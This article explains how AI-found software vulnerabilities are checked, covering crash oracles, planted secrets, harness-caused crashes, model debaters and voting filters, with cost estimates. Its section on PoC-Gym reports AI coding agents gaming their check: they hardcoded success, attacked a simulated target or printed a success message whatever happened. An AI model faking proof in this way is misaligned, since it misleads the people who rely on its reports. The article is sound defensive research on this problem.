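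One flaw was in binutils, a set of tools for inspecting compiled programs, in the code that decodes instructions for the TIC30 chip. The model's input could end up in the decoder for a different chip, the TIC4X. Coverage figures showed that the faulty function had never run, which the lack of a crash alone would not have revealed, and the model corrected the chip number in its file. In another case, only 10% of a function's code had run. The model concluded that the program was stopping early because of a zero the model had placed in the file.

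Desai and colleagues tested PAGENT on 203 known flaws from the CyberGym benchmark, found in ten C and C++ projects. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, PAGENT produced a crashing input for 130 of them, or 64%. The best competing agent, which used GPT-5, did so for 56, or 28%, although it had a written description of each flaw and the stack trace of a real crash. Without feedback from failed runs, PAGENT's successes with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by about 42%. The models are now old, so the gain from feedback is more informative than the totals.

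Binutils makes up about half of the test set and widens PAGENT's overall lead over the GPT-5 agent. PAGENT solved 64 of the 105 Binutils flaws, and the GPT-5 agent solved 19. Across the other nine projects, PAGENT solved 66 of 98 flaws and the GPT-5 agent solved 37, a much smaller but still clear lead.

The rule for success was also looser than the six steps above. Desai and colleagues counted a crash on the vulnerable build as a success and did not require the patched build to survive. On the patched builds, 32 of PAGENT's inputs still caused a crash, either because the patch was incomplete or because the input had found a different flaw. They think the main reason for these crashes is the coverage feedback, which encourages the model to run as much code as possible near its target, including code with flaws of its own. If all 32 belong to the 130 successes, only 98 inputs, or 48%, would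 have passed the comparison with the patched build. A maintainer would welcome the discovery of an unknown flaw, but a crash caused by one does not help a triager decide whether a particular report is right.

All 203 flaws were real, so a filter that required PAGENT to produce a crash would have discarded 36% of the genuine findings. The hypothetical scan described earlier had 209 findings, of which 9 were real. Half an hour of triage for each finding would cost about $7,500, or roughly $840 per confirmed vulnerability. If a proof-of-concept agent kept 64% of the real findings and none of the false ones, a person would read about six reports, for about $200 plus the machine costs, but the other three vulnerabilities would stay in the program. A better model would miss fewer, but a missing proof of concept is still weak evidence that a report is wrong.

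### What replaces the crash when memory is not at stake

The telnetd flaw that the developers had to patch twice involves no memory error. A remote user could supply a username that telnetd passed unchecked to the login program, which read it as a command option and skipped the password check. Both programs ran as written, so no sanitizer would have detected the flaw.

For such flaws, the tester needs an event that can happen only if the attack works. Testers commonly put a long random string in a file that outsiders should not be able to read, and count the attack as successful if it returns the string. A model that invents a convincing account of a break-in would still have only a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a random 128-bit string. The idea comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden text. Google uses it in kernelCTF, a programme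 that automatically checks attacks on the Linux kernel.

A database record can serve the same purpose. To test a claimed SQL injection that alters data, the tester creates a record that the attacker's account has no right to edit and gives the attacker a fresh random value. After the attack, the tester reads the record through a separate connection. The attack worked if the record contains that value. Accepting any change as proof would be riskier, because a program can damage its own data without the attacker controlling the result.

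Antiproof (Shakevsky et al.) extends this method to several kinds of harm. It first searches code with detectors, which are search rules that language models have written and refined from known vulnerabilities. The detectors are designed to over-report, so later stages have to remove the errors. For each candidate, a model tries to write two kinds of executable proof.

A proof of vulnerability runs against a copy of the program prepared to crash when the reported flaw occurs. For memory errors, a sanitizer triggers the crash. For other flaws, a model adds an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. If the model's analysis of the program is wrong, the assertion can be wrong too, which makes the proof unreliable.

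A proof of exploitability has to work against an ordinary deployment with no added assertions. The attacking model connects over the network, and a small separate program checks whether the model has gained one of six capabilities.

| Claimed capability | What the tester prepares | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | A script that would write a secret to a file | The file contains the secret |
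| Reading files | A file that contains a secret | The attack returns the secret |
| Writing files | A secret for the attacker, and a path with no file | A file with the secret appears at that path |
| Making the server send requests (server-side request forgery) | A secret for the attacker, and a listener on the internal network | The listener receives the secret from the target, not from the attacker |
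| Bypassing a login | A proxy that hands out a secret when a request reaches a protected page without authentication | The attack's output contains the secret |
| Denial of service | A monitor on the running service | The service crashes, stops responding or never finishes |

Another model inspects each test environment before any attack. It checks that the right version is running, that the deployment works and that an attacker with the stated privileges can reach the component. It also requires the evidence to come from the target or the operating system, because the easiest way to fake a proof of concept is to have the attacking program print the evidence itself. People also review the environments and the programs that decide whether an attack succeeded, but they can reuse each one they approve for many findings.

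### What Antiproof found

Shakevsky and colleagues ran Antiproof on 50 widely used open-source projects with 136 million lines of code. The detectors returned 17,574 candidates. The system accepted a proof of vulnerability for 1,212 of them, and it accepted 510 proofs of exploitability. The scan cost $2,828, or about 16 cents per candidate. Checking every candidate by hand, at half an hour and $36 each, would have taken almost 8,800 hours and cost $633,000. The $2,828 covers computing and model fees but not the researchers' time for reviewing environments. That time could easily cost more than the scan itself the first time, but it would matter less with each repetition.

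The counts of the two kinds of proof differ most in C. Added together, the C projects had 605 proofs of vulnerability and 98 proofs of exploitability, a ratio of 16%. The Python projects had 330 and 206, or 62%. FreeBSD had 180 and 3. These figures do not establish that many of the memory errors are harmless in practice, though they may be. Turning a memory error into a working attack can take great skill, and Shakevsky and colleagues point out that a rejected proof shows only that that attempt failed.

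It is also unclear how many of the 510 would pass expert review. Shakevsky and colleagues selected 100 findings for manual checking and disclosure and had received 12 CVE numbers when they wrote, but they do not report what share the reviewers confirmed. CVE numbers can take months, so the other 88 findings may still be valid. An accepted proof can also depend on an unrealistic environment or show behavior that the maintainers consider permitted.

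Antiproof with GPT-5.5 detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's Codex with the same model averaged 37 in runs limited to 30 minutes per target. The comparison probably favours Antiproof, because Shakevsky and colleagues refined its detectors on known vulnerabilities and describe no strict separation between those and the test set.

### Flaws that still lack a cheap oracle

Antiproof does not cover cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. An expert has to write and review a new oracle for any harm outside Antiproof's six capabilities. Oracles for some classes of flaw are hard even for an expert to write, because they need knowledge that nobody has put in machine-readable form.

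Authorisation logic is the most familiar case. A request that reaches a protected page without a login is easy to recognise, but an employee opening a colleague's salary record is harder to judge, because the program does the same thing for a manager who is entitled to see it. A secret planted in the record would show that someone had read it, but to tell whether the access was allowed, someone must first write down which kinds of record each role may see.

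Cryptographic misuse leaves even fewer traces. Data encrypted with a predictable key looks as random as data encrypted with a good one, and it decrypts correctly. To demonstrate the flaw, a tester has to recover the protected text, which may take a lot of computing or thousands of recorded messages, and the next mistake will need a different attack. Missing encryption is somewhat easier to detect because a listener on the network can notice readable text, but the tester still needs a rule for which connections should have been encrypted. The 66 known vulnerabilities include one in curl that Shakevsky and colleagues classify as missing encryption.

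Errors in the use of a protocol often appear only when two programs interact. In HTTP request smuggling, which the same test set represents with a flaw in the Python web server Gunicorn, two servers place the boundary between requests at different points, so an attacker can get a hidden request past the first server. Each server runs without error on its own. A tester can send the same bytes to both and compare how they divide them, but servers also differ in harmless ways, so a person who knows the specification has to decide which differences an attacker could use.

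## When a crash is not a vulnerability

Judging vulnerability reports by whether the program crashes can produce both false positives and false negatives. A report may pass even though the test itself caused the crash or the crash is of no use to an attacker, and triagers then waste time on it. A real flaw may also be rejected, and remain in the software, because nobody managed to make the program crash.

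### Crashes that the test program causes

Fuzzing tests code by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs until something fails. Because a library runs only when another program calls it, fuzzing one requires a fuzz harness, a small program that turns the generated bytes into calls to the library. Language models now write many of these harnesses. If a harness calls the library in a way that the documentation forbids, the library may crash, and the sanitizer's report looks much like the report of a real flaw.

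*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libaom, a video compression library. A video picture has one plane of brightness values and two planes of colour values. In the I420 format, each colour plane is a quarter of the size of the brightness plane, while in I444 all three are the same size. An AI-written harness set the format from the generated input but always reserved memory for I420. Whenever the format was I444, libaom read past the end of the colour planes.

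AddressSanitizer correctly reported a forbidden read of 475 bytes. Six of the eight functions in the stack trace belong to libaom and only the last belongs to the harness, so the fault appears to be deep inside the library. PromeFuzz, a system in which a model writes harnesses and judges the crashes, classified this one as a library bug. Its model had an accurate summary of the rules for the encoding function, but the rule about plane sizes is in a different file.

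Lyu and colleagues ran PromeFuzz and three other systems, including their own FuzzAgent, on up to 20 C and C++ libraries. They checked by hand every crash that a system had classified as a library bug. The last column of the table adds Contrast Security's figure of half an hour of triage, or $36, per finding. "Real defects" includes defects that are "just a bug".

| System | Crashes classified as library bugs | Real defects | Share false | Triage cost per real defect |
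|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94% | $640 |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% | $11,400 |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99% | $4,000 |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20% | $45 |

FuzzAgent's developers made this comparison, so the figures for competing tools may not hold elsewhere. PromeFuzz's developers reported a precision of 89.7% with a different model. Of PromeFuzz's 315 false findings in the comparison, 239 depended on facts that existed only while the program was running, such as whether an object was still valid. FuzzAgent recovers those values from the crashed program and shows them to the model before it decides.

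Other systems also produce many false crashes. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced 44 of 81 crashes to their harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 43 false crashes and 15 real ones for the HarnessAgent system. Its harnesses often called internal functions before the library was ready for them, or passed them buffers of the wrong size. An older system, described in *CKGFuzzer* (2024), attributed 168 of 199 distinct crashes to misuse of the library.

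People write faulty harnesses too. Sheng and colleagues used their QuartetFuzz system to audit 586 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. QuartetFuzz flagged 53 problems, and maintainers confirmed 45. Of the 35 harnesses that maintainers repaired, 14 had been causing false crashes. The audit cost about $720, or little more than a dollar per harness.

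When Sheng and colleagues offered AI-written harnesses to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, 58% never replied. Those that did reply mainly worried about a repeat of earlier automated reports, which had come with convincing sanitizer traces but described faults in the harness rather than in the project. QuartetFuzz now checks its harnesses before fuzzing starts. Of the 42 bugs it then reported, maintainers confirmed or fixed 29, rejected 2 and had not yet decided on 11. Sheng and colleagues give the false positive rate as 4.8%, which includes the undecided reports in the total. Among the 31 reports with a verdict, the rate is 6.5%.

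### Real failures with little security effect

Some crashes come from a genuine defect in the library and still give an attacker almost nothing. A common example is a read through a null pointer, an address of zero that programs use to mean "nothing here". Ordinary operating systems leave the memory around address zero empty, so the program stops at once, and the attacker neither learns a secret nor changes any data. (There are exceptions, for instance when the attacker can add a large offset to the pointer, or on small devices without memory protection.)

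The attacker may still gain from the crash itself. A request that takes down a server could cut off thousands of people, whereas someone whose laptop converter crashes on a file loses a few seconds. According to the article *Not a Security Issue*, curl's policy now includes null dereferences among the sixteen categories listed under the heading "Not security issues".

A failed assertion is harder to interpret. Many C projects compile assertions into test builds but leave them out of releases, so the failure shows only that a developer's assumption was wrong. The release might continue harmlessly past that point or corrupt memory. A triager can find out by rerunning the input on a build with the sanitizer but no assertions.

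Fuzzers also count a run as a failure if it exceeds a memory or time limit that the tester chooses. FuzzAgent reported that an input made libvpx, a video library, run out of memory. The maintainers closed the report because the video format permits pictures up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. A single uncompressed picture of that size takes up about 6.4 gigabytes at 1.5 bytes per pixel, so a library that follows the format correctly can exhaust an ordinary computer's memory.

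An older version of curl's policy does not treat a transfer that never ends as a security problem, because transfers also stall for non-malicious reasons and applications must already be able to handle that. The policy makes an exception for flaws that bypass the usual countermeasures. Under the same policy, a large memory leak can be a security problem, because an attacker could use it to exhaust the machine's memory.

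Test builds can crash where a release would not. Developers often disable checksums and signature checks for fuzzing, since random inputs would almost never pass them. An attacker can calculate a correct checksum, so a crash behind a disabled checksum is usually real. Forging a digital signature is much harder, so a crash behind a disabled signature check may be unreachable in the release. Sanitizers also make programs use more memory for each function call, so a deeply nested input may overflow the stack only in the test build. Rerunning the input on the release settles most of these cases.

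Crashes that require an unusual combination of options are harder to classify, because the released software does crash once someone turns those options on. The FreeBSD overflow that AISLE found is an example.

### Proofs of concept that never reach the flaw

For many flaws in Java libraries, the proof of concept is a program that calls the library. A model can write such a program to print a success message without attacking anything. A proof of concept that is a data file cannot print a message or replace the function under test.

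In *POC-GYM*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave three AI coding agents 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, in five classes: path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder), cross-site scripting, command injection, SQL injection and code injection. For each vulnerability, a model first turned the public description into a goal, such as making the target create a certain file, and a check, such as looking for that file. The agent could read the project's whole source code and had to write one Java program. PoC-Gym compiled the program and ran it against the vulnerable version. The program passed if it finished without an error and printed a success marker. The instructions allowed it to print the marker only after a check had confirmed the effect. If the program failed, the agent received the reasons and tried again, up to ten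 times.

In some runs the agent also received a trace, a suspected path from outside input to a dangerous operation. In those runs, the program also had to reach the end of that path.

Gezgin and colleagues then used an automatic comparison to check whether each program that passed the first test had run the code containing the known flaw. They inspected by hand only the programs that had not.

| Set-up | Runs | Passed PoC-Gym's own test | Reached the vulnerable code | Passes that missed it |
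|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 60 | 52 (87%) | 22 (37%) | 58% |
| With traces | 278 | 64 (23%) | 43 (15%) | 33% |
| Total | 338 | 116 (34%) | 65 (19%) | 44% |

Without traces, the small open model gpt-oss-20b had the most apparent successes, 18 out of 20, but only 5 of them reached the vulnerable code, the worst result of any model. GPT-5 had 17 apparent successes, 9 of which reached the vulnerable code.

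The inspection found that the programs had gone wrong in several ways. Some hardcoded the outcome. For a flaw in Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, the agent wrote its own scripting component and used it to carry out the supposed attack. Other programs simulated the target. To attack plexus-archiver, which unpacks archive files, an agent wrote a new unpacking routine containing the flaw from the CVE description and attacked that instead of the library.

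Bad validation was another cause of false positives. One Dubbo program checked whether its attack had created a file, then printed a success message either way. A program for Apache UIMA, a text-analysis framework, searched the library for methods with names like "unpack" or "extract" and called them with one combination of arguments after another. A program for the library plexus-utils created the expected file, but through normal, permitted use of the library.

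Running these programs on the patched version too would expose most of them, because a hardcoded or simulated attack would still succeed after the fix. But PoC-Gym runs them only on the vulnerable version.

Even some of the 65 successes may not be attacks, since a program can run faulty code without triggering the fault. In a log that Gezgin and colleagues present as a successful SQL injection, the proof of concept builds a query that "would be" vulnerable, finds its own payload in the query's text and reports success. A database error message containing a planted string would be much better evidence, and PoC-Gym's own guidance for SQL injection calls for one.

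### Real flaws that produce no crash

For 8 of the 20 vulnerabilities, none of the agents produced a program that reached the flaw. A project that rejected every report without a valid proof of concept would have discarded 40% of these real vulnerabilities. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. A memory sanitizer still wouldn't help them, because flaws in all five classes can occur without a memory error.

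A memory error causes no crash if the test never puts the library into the state that triggers it. The compression library zlib can store extra information in a header at the start of a compressed file. The code for this runs only if the calling program chooses the right mode, builds a header and passes it to zlib before compression begins. Lyu and colleagues show a valid harness that compresses data but never passes a header. A fuzzer could run that harness for years without reaching the header code, because no input can change the harness's sequence of calls. Even FuzzAgent's harnesses ran only about half of the branches (the possible outcomes of conditions in the code) in the 15 libraries on which all the systems worked, so the absence of crashes is no evidence about the other half.

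A faulty harness can also hide flaws. Repairs made after the audit of OSS-Fuzz harnesses exposed two bugs that the old harnesses had hidden. One was a read past the end of a buffer in the encryption library OpenSSL, where it had been in the code for the old DES cipher for more than 25 years.

The starting inputs also matter. A fuzzer that starts from nothing is unlikely to produce a valid web request or image, so it rarely gets past the first format check. Sheng and colleagues took 14 harnesses that had found no crash and reran them with starting inputs designed for their targets. The reruns found five more real bugs for about $500 in model fees, or about $100 per bug.

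Sometimes the triager cannot run the test. Reproducing a flaw in a network card's driver may require that card, and a calculation that overflows on 32-bit processors may give the right answer on a 64-bit laptop. The software may also fail to build. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds in which more than 9% failed, even though people had already configured those projects for fuzzing. The older curl policy excludes flaws that nobody can practically trigger on existing hardware, but a triager's lack of the right hardware is not evidence for or against the claim.

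Filters that remove crashes caused by the harness can also discard real flaws. CKGFuzzer's crash analysis counts every ambiguous case as misuse of the library, which spares maintainers false reports but risks discarding genuine ones. Its developers inspected a tenth of the 168 discarded crashes, and all of those were misuse. But with a sample of about 17, up to 16% of the discarded crashes, or about 27, could be real flaws (at 95% confidence). If a triager cannot reproduce a plausible claim, "unconfirmed" is a safer label than "false".

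### From a reproducible crash to an attack

Turning a crash into an attack takes increasing effort, as the bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom show.

To count as a vulnerability, a crash must first be reproducible and caused by a fault in the library. Showing this requires an input that crashes the program again and a check that the harness followed the library's rules. FuzzAgent recorded 1,098 crashes in 20 libraries, and 102 distinct bugs remained after automatic filtering and manual checks. Model fees averaged $3.17 per library, or about $3 per bug even if each of the five rounds cost that much. The triage in the table above adds $45, so people's time costs far more than the model. These figures exclude computing time.

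Next, the flaw must be reachable without the test harness. The evidence for this is a crash in a program that people really use, caused by input that an attacker could supply. Of the 21 bugs in libaom, Lyu and colleagues could trigger seven through the library's own command-line tools, using crafted files or command-line arguments. The files are better evidence than the arguments, because the person who runs a tool normally chooses its arguments. An attacker could supply them only through something like a website that passes its visitors' settings to the tool.

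This test takes minutes once a crafted file exists. The other 14 bugs may still be reachable through a browser or another program that uses libaom, and somebody would have to examine each program to find out. At $72 an hour, spending four hours on each would cost $288 per program.

Finally, the flaw must be exploitable. Eight of the 21 bugs were buffer overflows, and one of these lets an attacker choose where in memory the program writes. Operating systems make this harder to exploit by placing code and data at random addresses. Another of the 21 bugs defeats that protection by reading past a buffer and revealing addresses from neighbouring memory. Lyu and colleagues combined the two into an exploit that runs code remotely when a program encodes video with the optional SVC feature switched on. The maintainers have fixed the libaom flaws, which received four CVE numbers.

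At this stage the evidence should be a working attack on an ordinary release with realistic settings, but there are few published figures for what it costs to produce one. Antiproof's scan works out to less than $6 in computing and model fees per accepted proof of exploitability, but only about a fifth of those proofs came from C projects, where memory errors are common. If a specialist takes one week to build an attack on a memory error, the labour costs about $2,900 at the same wage.

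Fixing a crash often takes less work than finding out whether anyone could exploit it. Maintainers who can repair a memory error in an hour have little reason to spend a week investigating it, so they may fix it without determining whether it was exploitable. They face that question again when they have to choose a severity, decide whether to issue a CVE, or tell users how urgently to update.

### An oracle that passed its audit

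*MOSAIC-BENCH* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes an oracle with a much better record than PoC-Gym's. The benchmark tests whether AI coding agents write vulnerable code when given three programming tasks in a row that look harmless and create a flaw only in combination. It contains 199 such sequences for web applications, each with an attack script. After the agent finishes, the oracle installs its code in a fresh container, waits until the application responds, runs the script and reports whether the attack worked.

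To check for false positives, Steinberg and Gal sampled 100 cases that the oracle had labelled vulnerable, 20 from each of the five most common classes of flaw. They reinstalled each application, reran the script and examined the response by hand. All 100 attacks had achieved their stated effect. Finding no false positives in 100 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The five classes cover only 80 of the 199 sequences, and the audit left out less common classes such as command injection.

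Much of the oracle's reliability comes from the closed setting. The coding agent that writes the application does not write the attack script, so it cannot hardcode a success. In PoC-Gym, by contrast, the same agent writes the attack, the final check and the success message. Each MOSAIC-Bench script also tests for one known flaw in one known application. Before accepting a sequence, Steinberg and Gal confirmed that the script failed after the first and second tasks and worked only after the third. This check serves the same purpose as a comparison with a patched build.

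The benchmark's selection process also removed unstable cases. It rejected roughly 200 of about 400 candidate sequences, some 45% of them because the attack did not work consistently. Excluding such cases is sensible for a benchmark, but a maintainer who did the same would dismiss real flaws that are intermittent.

The benchmark's definition of a vulnerability is also fixed in advance. In one sequence, users can store arbitrary data fields in their own records. This does not change the users' permissions, although other code might later trust those fields. The oracle counts the stored fields as a successful attack, but a maintainer might call the same behaviour "just a bug". Rerunning the script by hand cannot resolve that disagreement.

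The audit did not cover wrong rejections. Steinberg and Gal argue that the oracle does not systematically miss flaws, because every script works on their own reference version of the vulnerable application. But an agent's version may contain the flaw in a form that the script does not try, in which case the oracle will label it secure.

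## Using models to filter findings before people see them

Many findings never get a working proof of concept, so scanning systems also have a second model read the code and look for reasons to reject the first model's claim. They can try this on any kind of flaw, including those that no sanitizer detects, and it usually costs much less than half an hour of an engineer's time. But a mistaken rejection removes a real vulnerability from the list before anyone has seen it.

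### The stages of a scanning system

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH, the company's scanning system, as of May 2026. By December, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), MDASH also ran Deep Scan, a GitHub service for audits and major releases that was still in private preview.

MDASH works in five stages. It first indexes the source code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in. Specialised agents then search the code and write up suspected flaws with their evidence. A second group of agents, the debaters, argues for and against the claim that an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw. The fourth stage merges findings that describe the same flaw, for instance because one patch would fix them all. In the last stage, MDASH tries to build and run an input that triggers the flaw, using AddressSanitizer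 for C and C++. Microsoft attempts this only for classes of flaw that allow it, so some findings presumably reach a person with only the debate to support them.

More than 100 agents, running on several models, share this work. A leading model does the hardest reasoning, smaller and cheaper distilled models handle the high-volume debating, and a second leading model provides an independent assessment. Microsoft treats a failed attempt to refute a finding as evidence that the finding is real.

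Surviving the debate is stronger evidence that a finding is real when the debater is better at refuting false findings. Suppose that 4% of the findings are real and that 90% of the real ones survive the debate. If 20% of the false ones also survive, a surviving finding has a 16% chance of being real. If 80% of the false ones survive, the chance is 4.5%, barely higher than the 4% before the debate.

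To find one of the 16 Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft credits to MDASH, the agents had to piece together code from six source files. The flaw is in IKEEXT, a service that negotiates encryption keys for VPNs. When a message arrives in fragments, the service copies a record about it byte for byte, including the address of a block of memory that the attacker has filled. Two parts of the program then release the same block, each as if it were the only owner. The best evidence for the flaw is in one of the six files, where the same kind of copy is followed by the step that is missing here.

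Whether the flaw can be triggered also depends on the machine's configuration. Anyone on the network can trigger it with two packets, but only if the machine is running the service and has a policy for answering such requests, as a VPN server does. An agent given only the faulty copy could not determine whether an attacker can reach it.

Cloudflare runs about fifty searching agents at a time. They can compile and run test code, so a finding may already have a proof of concept before it reaches the checker. The checker is a single agent, with a different prompt and model, that re-reads the code and tries to disprove the finding. It cannot report findings of its own. Cloudflare does not explain this rule, but a likely reason is that models are biased towards finding something, so the checker would add to the list it is meant to shorten. Cloudflare considers having two agents deliberately disagree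 far more effective than telling one agent to be careful, but it publishes no counts.

Cloudflare's system also has a stage that counters over-filtering. The searching agents flag areas they touched but did not cover thoroughly, and the system puts those areas back in the queue.

### What a second reader can catch

A checker is most useful when the evidence against a finding is somewhere the first model did not look. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a simple example from GitHub's code review tool, which looks for all kinds of bugs. One reviewing agent warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. A second agent opened another file and found that the app already handled missing products, so it had grounds to drop the warning.

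Other refutations require following a value through code that looks dangerous. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a Java program that stores a user's input in a table under one key and a harmless constant under another, then reads the constant and puts it into a system command. The code analysers CodeQL and Semgrep both report a command injection because they detect that user input enters the table and a value leaves it, but don't track which value is stored under which key. A model that tracks the keys can reject the alert.

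A checker may also need to know what the program is for, because a library function that runs commands may be doing what its developers intended. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), GitHub security researcher Peter Stöckli explains that his team's agents first list a program's entry points and the intended purpose of most of them.

*VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the refutation into smaller questions. Specialised agents examine a C or C++ function and report anything suspicious, and another agent merges overlapping reports. A planning agent then writes down what must be true for each flaw to occur, such as "the input is longer than the buffer", and the path the data would have to take. It must not drop a finding merely because the path contains a safety check. A checking agent then searches the surrounding code for evidence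 on each condition, using Joern, a tool that maps which functions call which. If the evidence contradicts a condition that the flaw depends on, the system rejects the finding. A final agent checks whether the path exists and whether anything along it would stop an attack.

In an example from the VulAgent paper, function C copies its input into a buffer with strcpy, and the suspected flaw requires a long input. Function A, which calls C, returns early if the input has more than 256 characters, so the checking agent marks that condition as contradicted and VulAgent rejects the finding.

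This verdict is reasonable, but it could be wrong in two ways. Function C has another caller, function B, and the explanation mentions no length check there. An attacker who can reach C through B would bypass the check in A. That check also allows an input of exactly 256 characters, which takes up 257 bytes with the terminating zero byte. If the buffer has 256 bytes, strcpy writes one byte too many. Because a single safeguard can make a finding look false, an agent has to examine every caller and compare the limit with the buffer's actual size before it can safely reject the finding.

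### How a filter can raise precision and lose vulnerabilities

A simpler way to filter findings is by vote. Lite, the cheapest tier of GitHub's review tool, sends each code change to four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them flag the same issue. This can filter out a bug that only one reviewer spots.

Suppose a program has 10 vulnerabilities and 200 harmless places that look suspicious. Each of four reviewers independently notices a given vulnerability half the time and wrongly flags a given harmless place 10% of the time. The table shows what a triager would receive at different thresholds, assuming each finding takes half an hour to triage and costs $36.

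| Votes needed | Vulnerabilities kept, of 10 | False findings | Precision | Triage cost | Cost per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 69 | 12% | $2,810 | $300 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 10 | 40% | $620 | $91 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 81% | $140 | $45 |

Requiring three votes gives the highest precision and the lowest cost per confirmed vulnerability, but it discards more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities. The cost of each additional vulnerability is more useful for choosing a threshold. Requiring two votes instead of three keeps 3.8 more vulnerabilities at about $130 each. Requiring only one keeps another 2.5 at about $880 each, or $7,000 each if a finding takes four hours to check. Whether they are worth that cost depends on the damage the flaws could do, so a bank's login page and a hobby project should use different thresholds.

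The example also assumes that the reviewers err independently. If all four overlook the same safety check, they will all report the same false flaw. In the extreme case where their false alarms always coincide, 20 false findings get through at every threshold. Precision would then fall from 32% with one vote to 14% with three, because the stricter rule would remove only real vulnerabilities.

Real models are somewhere in between. Even with a second agent asked for confirmation, the models that Pinzger and colleagues tested still confirmed flaws in at least 23% of patched functions. Using models from different companies should make shared mistakes less common. GitHub tried this on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best set-up with one model. This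 modest gain is in bugs caught, and it doesn't measure how many false alarms the two models share.

GitHub's three tiers give a rough idea of what more thorough reviewing costs. GitHub estimated that Lite caught 57% of issues at a median price of $0.19 per review. The Balanced tier, with three reviewers and an agent that checks their findings, caught 61% for $1.18. Max, with eight reviewers from three models and a checking agent, caught 67% for $7.90. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. These are GitHub's own figures, and it tested Max only on internal code changes at GitHub and Microsoft.

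### Controlled tests of filtering

Xiong and Zhang tested models purely as filters, on alerts from conventional code analysers. Their main test set, the OWASP Benchmark, contains 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are not. They ran four analysers on these programs and collected every program that at least one analyser flagged. Three agent tools (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent), each running Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or DeepSeek Chat, then classified each alert as real or false. The researchers disabled web browsing where they could, so that the agents could not look up the answers.

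The analysers had flagged over 92% of the harmless programs, or about 1,220. The best combination of agent and model reduced that to 6.3%, or about 83. The remaining errors were mostly in cryptography and security policy.

Half the programs in this test set are vulnerable. At the base rate of the hypothetical program described earlier, a filter with a 6.3% false alarm rate would have a precision of only 1.6%, even if it kept every real finding. However, ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than programs designed to look dangerous.

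The other two test sets are closer to ordinary work. On a sample of 50 cases from real Java projects, the best combination recognised 93.3% of the false CodeQL alerts. The second set consisted of C and C++ alerts from OSS-Fuzz that were newer than the model's training data. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5% of the false ones, while the same model with a single prompt and no tools recognised 36.4%. Most of the gain came from moving between files over several steps, and giving the model more code at the start helped less. The two percentages match 21 and 8 out of 22, so the set may have contained only 22 false alerts, and both figures could be quite imprecise.

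Agents did not help every model; DeepSeek Chat did best with a plain prompt. The choice of agent tool affects accuracy, and computing costs differed widely between the three tools.

Xiong and Zhang warn that aggressive filtering can suppress true vulnerabilities. They report a precision of 95.5% for the OSS-Fuzz test. If that refers to the alerts the agent dismissed, about one dismissal in 22 was a mistake. But a filter can reach that precision while discarding every real vulnerability. If it dismissed all 209 findings of the hypothetical scan, it would be right about 200 of them, a precision of 95.7%, and wrong about all nine real vulnerabilities. Anyone choosing a filter should ask what share of the real findings it keeps.

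Wang and colleagues tested VulAgent on PrimeVul and SVEN, two collections of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Its false positive rate was about 36% lower on average than that of other systems based on language models, and it judged both versions of a pair correctly 246% more often on average and up to 450% more often. Such large percentage gains can start from a low baseline. For example, an increase from 2% of pairs to 11% is a 450% improvement. In the hypothetical scan, a 36% reduction would still leave 128 of the 200 false findings, and precision would rise only from 4.3% to 6.6% even if VulAgent kept all nine vulnerabilities.

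Missing context may have limited VulAgent's performance on SVEN. In that test, the checking agent received only the project's name, its libraries, and the functions defined or called in the same file, so it would have missed a length check in a caller from another file.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably filter better.

### Microsoft's test with planted flaws

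The best published result for a complete system comes from Microsoft, which ran MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver it uses to interview security researchers. Microsoft had planted 21 flaws in the driver, including locking errors and uses of memory after it was freed. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives. Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

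Microsoft was testing its own product on a private target, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. It also claims no false positives only "in this run". Separate runs of the same model can find different bugs, so a second run might have missed a flaw or reported a false one.

High precision is also much easier to achieve on the driver than on well-maintained software. Microsoft does not give the driver's size. If it had 200 functions without flaws and none raised a false alarm, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At the hypothetical program's base rate, precision could then be as low as about 6%. Planted flaws may also be easier to recognise than natural ones, because somebody planted them for candidates to find within an interview.

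Microsoft measured MDASH's recall on real Windows code by running it on old versions of two components and checking whether it found the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had since confirmed. MDASH found 96% of 28 in the file-logging driver clfs.sys and all 7 in the networking driver tcpip.sys. Because tcpip.sys had only seven cases, the true recall on similar flaws could be as low as 65%. Microsoft cautions that the results do not predict how many future flaws the system will find.

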